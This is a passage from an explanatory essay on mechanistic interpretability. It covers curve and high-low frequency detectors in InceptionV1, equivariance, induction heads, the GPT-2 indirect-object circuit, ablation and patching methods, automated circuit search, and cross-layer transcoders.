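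Researchers can test what a neuron responds to by sampling ordinary photographs across the whole range of its activations. *Curve Detectors* concentrates on one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right orientation. Weak activations were more mixed. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to misfires on noisy images and to labelling errors, since some of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

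The neuron also fired weakly or not at all for most of the images he labelled as curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves, so they did not report what share of curves the neuron detects. There is thus better evidence that strong firing indicates a curve than that the neuron reliably fires strongly when a curve is present.

Researchers also used synthetic images to test curves without clocks or wheels. Simple drawings of curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changing the colour made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The response therefore does not depend on particular objects, and it is not the same for every bent line. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes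 in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

For the joint tuning argument, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of the neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. Ten unrelated neurons that each happened to respond to some curved object would not show this pattern.

The weights leading into the neurons can help show whether the neurons have a second function. Anything else that triggered the neurons would have to act through some of these weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of another trigger among the large weights, but they did not understand the many small ones.

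Later layers use these neurons as one would expect of curve detectors. Neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, in arrangements that suit each shape. The network therefore makes use of the response to curves, which is not just a by-product.

Finally, Olah set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would detect curves by the algorithm he and his colleagues had described. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared this network with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah put the size of the handmade circuit at around 50,000 parameters and noted that Olah had not looked at the original weights. An account that was too vague,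 or that lacked an essential step, would not have produced a working detector. But the handmade network did not cope with varied colours and textures as InceptionV1 does, so the account leaves out some of what the original weights do.

Together, the seven arguments do not rule out a second trigger, and Olah and colleagues concluded only that any such trigger must be rare or weak. The arguments also do not measure how much InceptionV1's final labels depend on these ten neurons. All seven are about single neurons, and later work has questioned whether the single neuron is the right unit to explain.

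### Gaps between the ten neurons

The preferred orientations of the ten neurons do not cover the circle evenly. *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers and found curve features for several of the missing orientations. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This looks like superposition, although Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey.

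Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are slices of a single continuous variable. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each dictionary entry is a block of several directions that switch on together. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the position inside the block gave the orientation. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, this position traces a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues split into waves:

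m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here θ is the curve's orientation, m(θ) is what the block adds to the layer's activations (measured from its average), and a_ω and b_ω are fixed directions. The wave with ω = 1 repeats only after a full turn, so it distinguishes an arch from a bowl, and it accounts for 59 per cent of the variance. The wave with ω = 2 repeats after half a turn, so it has the same value for arches and bowls, and it accounts for 18 per cent. The third wave repeats after a third of a turn and accounts for 12 per cent. The second wave could explain neurons that Olah's group had already noticed, whose responses repeat every 180 degrees.

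This is compatible with the reading of the weights, because the next layer still receives its input neuron by neuron. But it makes the number ten look less important, because on this view the neurons sample a variable that has no natural divisions.

### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers can recognise features they did not already have in mind. They expected to find curve detectors, since neuroscientists already knew of similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family of fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a. These neurons respond to fine, busy detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or blurry areas (low spatial frequency) on the other. Each neuron prefers this transition in a particular direction, and together the fifteen cover the full circle of directions.

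The neurons typically fire at a sharply focused object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the latticework of a microphone. They also fire at the text of a watermark and at the line between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. They provide useful evidence of an object boundary, but they are not boundary detectors, because they can fire where no object ends.

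A network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have a direction, or place directionless detectors of fine and smooth texture on opposite sides. The weights are evidence for the second. For one detector, most of the large weights came from two groups of earlier neurons. One group excited it from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other did the reverse. The same two groups fed all the other detectors in the family, with the sides rotated.

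To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. Let W(c, p, d) be the weight from earlier neuron c, at position p, to detector d. The method looks for two lists, h and l, and two spatial patterns, H and L, such that

W(c, p, d) ≈ h(c) · H(p, d) + l(c) · L(p, d)

The numbers in h and l cannot be negative, so each list describes a mixture of earlier neurons. H and L can take either sign, because a mixture can excite the detector from one side and inhibit it from the other. The factorization uses only the weights, with no information about what any neuron responds to. Even so, feature visualization produced fine texture for the first mixture and smooth texture for the second. When the researchers showed the network synthetic patterns, the first mixture responded to high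 frequencies and the second to low ones, largely regardless of the patterns' orientation.

The spatial patterns H and L are almost exact opposites. Where the high-frequency mixture excites a detector, the low-frequency mixture inhibits it, and vice versa. One neuron in an earlier layer seemed likely to be an exception, because it already responded to a contrast between two textures. If the network used that contrast, the neuron's weights should have formed a positive stripe down the middle of the grid. Instead, they followed the high-frequency mixture's pattern.

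In the next layer, mixed3b, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect some kind of boundary. One of them responds to vertical boundaries and receives strong excitation from the detectors for both left-to-right and right-to-left transitions, which makes sense because an object can be on either side of its edge. It combines this evidence with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Negative weights from the detectors can also suppress a neuron where a frequency change suggests a boundary, so that it responds only where a surface continues.

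The researchers found similar neurons in other convolutional networks at similar depths. The detectors appear about 33 per cent of the way through the layers of InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and about 29 per cent of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again produced one high-frequency and one low-frequency mixture. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between neurons, because it shows that the detectors are built in the same way as well as responding in the same way. It also addresses the concern that a narrow step between the two layers in InceptionV1 might have made the mixtures unusually clean, since the other networks lack that step.

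The evidence is thinner for networks trained on different pictures. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the researchers found only approximate candidates for three directions. (Neuroscientists have since reported matching cells in the mouse.)

### The dog-head circuit

A dog's head is a more complex pattern than a curve or a texture change, and the circuit that recognises it in InceptionV1 spans four layers. Over three of those layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. It ends in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

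A simplified formula shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place:

left pathway = max(0, L − R)
right pathway = max(0, R − L)
final neuron = left pathway + right pathway

The final neuron's activation is 1 when L = 1 and R = 0, or when L = 0 and R = 1. When L = R = 1, both pathways go to zero, and so does the final neuron. Olah and colleagues therefore describe the circuit as having some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Without the inhibition, a jumble of features from both kinds of head would excite the final neuron most.

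The spatial weights fit this account. A head detector excites the neurons for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of excitation for the two kinds of head extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence about parts of the head reaches the final neurons more directly, outside the two pathways. They planned a separate article to test their account by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles Distill lists in the series is devoted to this circuit. Their account of the dog-head circuit is therefore based on a detailed reading of the weights, without the set of tests that the curve detectors went through.

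### Motifs

The same wiring patterns recurred in different circuits. Olah and colleagues called them motifs, a term systems biologists use for recurring patterns in networks of genes or biological neurons. The dog-head circuit contains a motif they named "unioning over cases," in which the network detects several cases separately and then combines them in a neuron that responds to any of them. An earlier and simpler example is a neuron that detects an edge whichever side is darker, by combining detectors for the two cases.

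Another motif is equivariance, in which changing the input in a certain way has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. In symbols,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the image, f(x) is the list of activations, and g is the change. For ten evenly spaced curve detectors, turning the image by 36 degrees would move each activation to the next neuron in the family. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, also found families that differ in size or hue, and many mirrored pairs in the middle layers.

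The symmetry extends to the weights. If T is a rotation that turns neuron a into T(a) and neuron b into T(b), then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Circuits in vision networks differ in whether their input and output features have an orientation. High-low frequency detectors have one, although the texture mixtures that feed them do not. A circle detector has no orientation but takes input from curve detectors of every orientation. When early curve detectors feed full curve detectors, both have an orientation, and the weight between them depends on the angle between their orientations.

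Equivariance saves work because someone who understands one member of a family largely understands the rest. Shah estimates that this reduces the work for the curve circuit about 50-fold. Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to make a successful prediction. They trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, and expected it to contain the families they knew from InceptionV1. The network classified images very badly, but it contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors of parted fur.

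Real families of equivariant neurons are less regular than the formulas. Some have missing members, and a neuron may have connections that its rotated counterparts lack. A researcher who studied only one template would overlook these differences. It is also unclear how far equivariance extends beyond images. Shah wondered whether it is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision.

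### Predicting what an edit will do

Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. For instance, swapping the two texture mixtures in a high-low frequency detector should reverse the direction it prefers. Rotating all the weight grids that feed a curve detector by 90 degrees, and replacing each early detector with the one 90 degrees further round, should rotate its preferred curve by the same amount. If the edited neuron did something else, the account of the circuit would be wrong or incomplete.

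Coarser edits reveal less about how a circuit works. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes sparse circuits in vision transformers, each responsible for recognising one class of image. Switching off a circuit associated with violent content changed how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, interpreted an image. This shows that the circuit affects the output, but the result is consistent with many different explanations of the steps inside it.

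### Whether these are the easy cases

The best-tested examples all come from early layers, where features are simple and often come in rotated families. Researchers chose these examples partly for convenience. Olah and colleagues say they picked the curve detectors in their article on equivariance because the weights were clean and the spacing was even. The first five layers contain about a tenth of InceptionV1's neurons, and even there, researchers have found no simple description for some neurons. The high-low frequency detectors show that people can understand a feature that was not obvious in advance, but they are still an early-layer family with a simple geometry.

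In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers annotated a broader sample of about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features across every layer of three vision transformers. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found randomly sampled features easier to interpret than neurons. Features in the middle layers, some of which tracked the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. These results partly support the objection, although features do not simply become harder to interpret with depth.

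The same researchers looked for circuits automatically, in 1,500 randomly chosen photographs. They measured faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score for the correct class relative to the average class, C is the circuit, G is the full set of features and ∅ is an empty circuit. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94 per cent for one transformer, 85 for another and 82 for the third, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for circuits made of random features. When the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its later features fell by about 54 per cent, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for the random circuits. The circuits therefore recover most of the score, but the evidence that each step causes the next is more modest.

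One circuit studied in detail closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed curve detectors, and line and curve detectors together feed a detector of more complex curves. This example was also hand-picked, but it comes from a network with a very different design.

They also tested circuits near the output. The circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in the training photographs. If the transformer was relying on graffiti, switching off that feature should make it better at telling freight cars from graffiti alone. The researchers switched off such features for seven classes with known misleading cues. The average score for separating the object from its misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy barely changed.

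These circuits are less detailed than the account of the curve detectors. To keep them small enough to read, the researchers averaged each feature over the whole image and traced features along the residual stream, bypassing the attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits therefore show which features contribute to which, but not how attention moves information between parts of the image.

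## Circuits of attention heads in language models

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, so a language model relies on them whenever it uses an earlier word to predict the next one. In most early circuits for language models, each node is a whole head, a coarser unit than the features in vision circuits.

### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head takes information from. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what information it takes and how that changes the output.

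Let xᵢ be the list of numbers in the residual stream at token i. The head multiplies xᵢ by a table of weights W_Q to get a "query", and multiplies the list at each token j by another table, W_K, to get a "key". The better the query and key match, the higher the score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A step called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights A(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. Token i can look only at itself and at earlier tokens. The head then adds this to the stream at token i:

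output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_V extracts information from the stream at token j, and W_O writes it into the stream at token i. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum, which makes the OV part much easier to analyse.

In a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP layer, researchers can express both circuits directly in terms of tokens. If W_E is the table that encodes tokens as numbers and W_U the one that turns the final numbers into a score for each possible next token, the two circuits become

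QK: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E
OV: W_U W_OV W_E

Each entry in the first table gives the attention score between two tokens, and each entry in the second gives the change in one token's output score when the head looks at another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so nobody can keep even this simple model in mind as a whole. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found a lot of copying. By their summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly raised the output score of whatever token they looked at.

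The division into two parts also explains why a head can promote wrong combinations of words. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit doesn't receive the word the head attends from, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

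### How heads combine

Heads in different layers can work together because each adds its output to the residual stream, where later heads can use it. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes what information it moves from them.

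K-composition allows a comparison that a single head can't make. Suppose a head in the first layer always looks at the previous token, and write its output-value table as W′_OV. After the first layer, the stream at token j contains xⱼ + W′_OV xⱼ₋₁. If a head in the second layer computes its keys from this stream, its score is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK W′_OV xⱼ₋₁

(This leaves out what the first head added at token i.) The second term compares token i with the token before j. In a one-layer model, the score depends only on the two tokens and their positions.

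### The induction head, token by token

An induction head uses that second term to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) illustrate this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* with a sentence about Aunt Sally. In a shorter version, a model has read "Aunt Sally laughed because Aunt" and has to predict the next token.

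In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information to each token about the one before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Aunt" looks for a token marked as coming after "Aunt". With invented scores of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, the result is:

| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score from the final "Aunt" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.7% |
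| Sally | after "Aunt" | 5 | 97% |
| laughed | after "Sally" | 0 | 0.7% |
| because | after "laughed" | 0 | 0.7% |
| Aunt | after "because" | 0 | 0.7% |

The head's OV circuit then copies "Sally", which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token. The head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current token. It does not attend mainly to the first "Aunt" itself.

This procedure does not require "Aunt" and "Sally" to have appeared together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others does not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

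In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah later restated the mechanism in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into a feature prev(X), which indicates that X was present one token earlier. An induction head matches X with prev(X), and its OV circuit turns a feature Y into say(Y), which makes the model produce output with that feature. On this account, the features need not represent particular words, so the same circuit could also complete more abstract patterns.

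### An abrupt change during training

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to investigate whether induction heads are responsible for this ability (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's score.

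Induction heads and in-context learning both appeared suddenly. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed level. (A nat is a unit of loss. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to be visible as a bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

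Things that happen together need not cause one another, and most of these models had read the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change gives a single layer what it normally lacks, and one-layer models with the change developed in-context learning. Deeper models developed it earlier with the change than without it.

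Olsson and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in small models. In models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. But switching off most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Their explanation is that a damaged model predicts early tokens worse, which leaves more room for context to improve later predictions.

They did not run this experiment on their largest models, and they described the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in those models as correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched words across languages. This shows that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples are weak evidence of how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

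### Three parts behind one jump

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a much smaller setting to look for the cause of the sudden change. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers on short sequences, each containing two handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a character to label. Accuracy first levelled off at 50 per cent, while the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

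Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which forces part of the network to behave as if it had already finished learning, from the start of training. By clamping different parts, they found three sub-circuits:

- the previous-token head
- the matching of queries with keys
- the copying of the label to the output

When they clamped everything except the copying, or everything except the matching, the loss fell much more smoothly. The jump seems to happen because the three have to develop together.

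A toy version with three numbers shows why. Suppose a, b and c stand for the strength of the three parts, and the network needs their product to be 1, with the loss L = ½(1 − abc)². The slope for a is

∂L/∂a = −(1 − abc) · bc

The size of the slope is only about 0.01 if all three numbers start at 0.1, but it is 0.9 if b and c are already 1. Each part therefore learns very slowly until the others improve, and then all of them speed up.

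The decomposition also explained the timing of the jump. Training on more kinds of character delayed matching but not copying, while using more labels delayed copying but not matching. In the complete network, both changes appeared only as a later jump.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order in which the parts appear in an even simpler model. They proved that 19 numbers can summarise the weights throughout training, then found in experiments that only three of them make up the induction head. Copying emerges first, then matching, then the previous-token step. Copying is useful from the start because even an untrained head returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct answer. With N pairs of items and labels in the context, the time copying takes to emerge is proportional to N,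 and the time for the whole induction head is proportional to N², so doubling a long context would make the head take about four times as long to appear.

The proof of the order assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs don't overlap, and that only those three numbers can change. Both studies used artificial tasks, so they provide a plausible explanation for the jump in language models but don't show that it is the correct one.

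### Ablation and patching

Researchers test claims about attention heads by changing the heads' activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with either zero (zero ablation) or its average output over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation). Patching replaces the head's output with its output on one other input.

Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". We can measure how strongly it favors "Mary" by subtracting its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Suppose this difference is 3, and two heads contribute to it. Head A contributes 2 here but −2 if Mary and John swap roles, so its average across the two versions is 0. Head B contributes 1 in every sentence, whichever name is correct.

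| Change | Lead after changing head A | Lead after changing head B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 1 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 3 |
| Patching from the sentence with swapped roles | −1 | 3 |

Zero ablation makes both heads look relevant. Mean ablation and patching show that only head A carries information about which name is correct, and patching head A reverses the model's answer. The example assumes that the intervention doesn't change how the rest of the model behaves, which is not always true of real models.

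### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they named indirect object identification. The model scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, with an average lead of 3.56.

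A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that together carry out something close to this:

| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark "went" as coming after the first "John" |
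| Induction heads | 4 | Look from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Look from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are off |

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to another component and keeps the other heads' outputs fixed. They found the name movers first. To check that these heads copy names, they passed names through the heads' OV circuits. The same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

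The S-inhibition heads, one step further back in the circuit, could influence the name movers by passing on the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by patching these heads with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name information reduced the lead from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position information reduced it to −0.99, so that "John" scored higher, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. Position therefore matters more than the name. The heads partly pass on something like a pointer, which indicates where the unwanted name is without repeating it.

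That pointer comes partly from the induction heads, which is surprising because in "Aunt Sally laughed because Aunt" they predict "Sally", the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. If they did only that here, they would predict "went" after the second "John". Instead, their output helps indicate that "John" has already occurred, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. They also could only guess at the purpose of the negative name movers, suggesting that these heads might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

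### The heads that take over

Switching off all three name movers reduced Mary's lead by only 5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Other heads that had previously contributed little now copied the correct name, and one negative name mover now favoured it. The researchers called eight of the heads with the largest effects backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation, while the others were more varied.

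Dropout is a suspected cause of backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But Singh and colleagues found spare induction heads in networks trained without dropout. Accuracy was still about 98 per cent when they removed the strongest head, and also when they kept that head and removed all the others in its layer. Redundancy therefore doesn't require dropout, although these spare heads were already active before the removal, unlike backup heads that step in only afterwards.

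Single ablations are misleading when attention heads are redundant. If removing a head has little effect, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may be doing the same job. Singh and colleagues got clearer results by switching off a whole layer of heads and turning them back on one at a time.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit can work well and still leave out parts that the model uses, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. In these tests, F is the average lead of the correct name, M is the full model, and C is the circuit, which they ran by mean-ablating all the other heads. K is any set of heads in the circuit, v is a single head, and "∖" means "without".

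- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: for every v, |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v))| should be large for at least one K.

The completeness test detects duplicate circuits that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. An explanation containing just one circuit passes the faithfulness test. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the model and the explanation, the model still works, while nothing is left in the explanation.

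The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's lead of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. It also seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. However, a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. In the minimality test, every head changed the lead by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of K, but the effects varied widely. Removing the fourth S-inhibition head after the other three reduced the lead from 1.01 to 0.24 in one case, whereas the weakest backup heads changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

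Faithfulness is the easiest of the three criteria to measure, and on that test alone, a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads beat the larger one, with a gap of just 0.1. But it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, which showed that it left out more of what the model can do.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model suppresses whichever name appears twice, repeating the correct name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing about the circuit.

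The account covers only the attention heads. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together reduced the lead to −1.1. The MLP layers evidently do something necessary for the task that the account does not explain.

### Automating the search

Researchers did a great deal of work by hand to find this circuit, which carries out one simple behaviour in a small model. The task has since become a standard test for new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, partly because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score.

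Automated methods treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from one component to any later one that can use its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of choosing among these edges.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes one edge at a time and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it leaves the edge out. The method is slow because it repeats ordinary ablation thousands of times.

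Edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues in 2024, estimates the effect of every edge without removing each in turn. If an edge carries a on the original input and a′ on an altered one, and m is the measure of behaviour, then

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly as a moves to a′, so it can be wrong where the network's response is nonlinear.

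Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues also published in 2024, turns the search for a circuit into a training problem. It gives every edge a switch and adjusts the switches by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss rewards circuits that preserve the behaviour and penalises those with many edges. Because the method adjusts all the switches together, it can account for how edges depend on one another. Chen and colleagues report that methods of this type tend to do better than removing edges step by step.

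With all of these methods, a researcher still has to use judgement in choosing the behaviour, the measure, the threshold and what to put in place of the missing parts. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They used mean ablation instead, with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so averages from those sentences would have preserved that information, and the duplicate-token heads might have looked unnecessary.

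The choice of ablation method also affects what a circuit explains. Averages from sentences with three names still contain the information that a name should come next, so Wang and colleagues' circuit explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Chen and colleagues note that circuits found with patched or average activations usually stop working when everything outside them is set to zero. They therefore used zero ablation in their own searches, and found different circuits for this same task that had few edges in common. A circuit that passes this stricter test must itself produce the background activity that mean ablation leaves in place.

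## Tracing circuits through large language models

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names consists entirely of attention heads, although GPT-2 small fails at the task without its MLP layers. To trace a computation through those layers too, researchers need units smaller than a layer and a way to calculate how one unit affects another.

Sparse autoencoders provide small units, but each autoencoder describes the activations at a single point in the network, and an MLP layer often lies between one such point and the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on the state of all those neurons. They replaced the whole MLP layer with a transcoder that has only a few features active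 at a time. Researchers can then trace influence from feature to feature without going through the original neurons.

### A stand-in for every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a single transcoder for all the MLP layers of a model. Each feature in this cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

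a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU keeps a number that is above a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty, with y_ℓ as the real MLP output:

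L = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

Here λ and c are constants, and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's output weights. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders let features write to many layers because language models often repeat the same signal in layer after layer. When the 18-layer model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The result is much easier to read, but it no longer has the same sequence of steps as the model.

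Training such a transcoder takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers can then use it for any number of prompts.

### From the stand-in to a graph

The transcoder is not accurate enough to simply take the place of the MLP layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made this replacement in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of their test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or found very easy.)

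They therefore adjust the stand-in to each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold these fixed in the stand-in. They also add the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate as a constant error term. If one number in the real output is 5 and the estimate is 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

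The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

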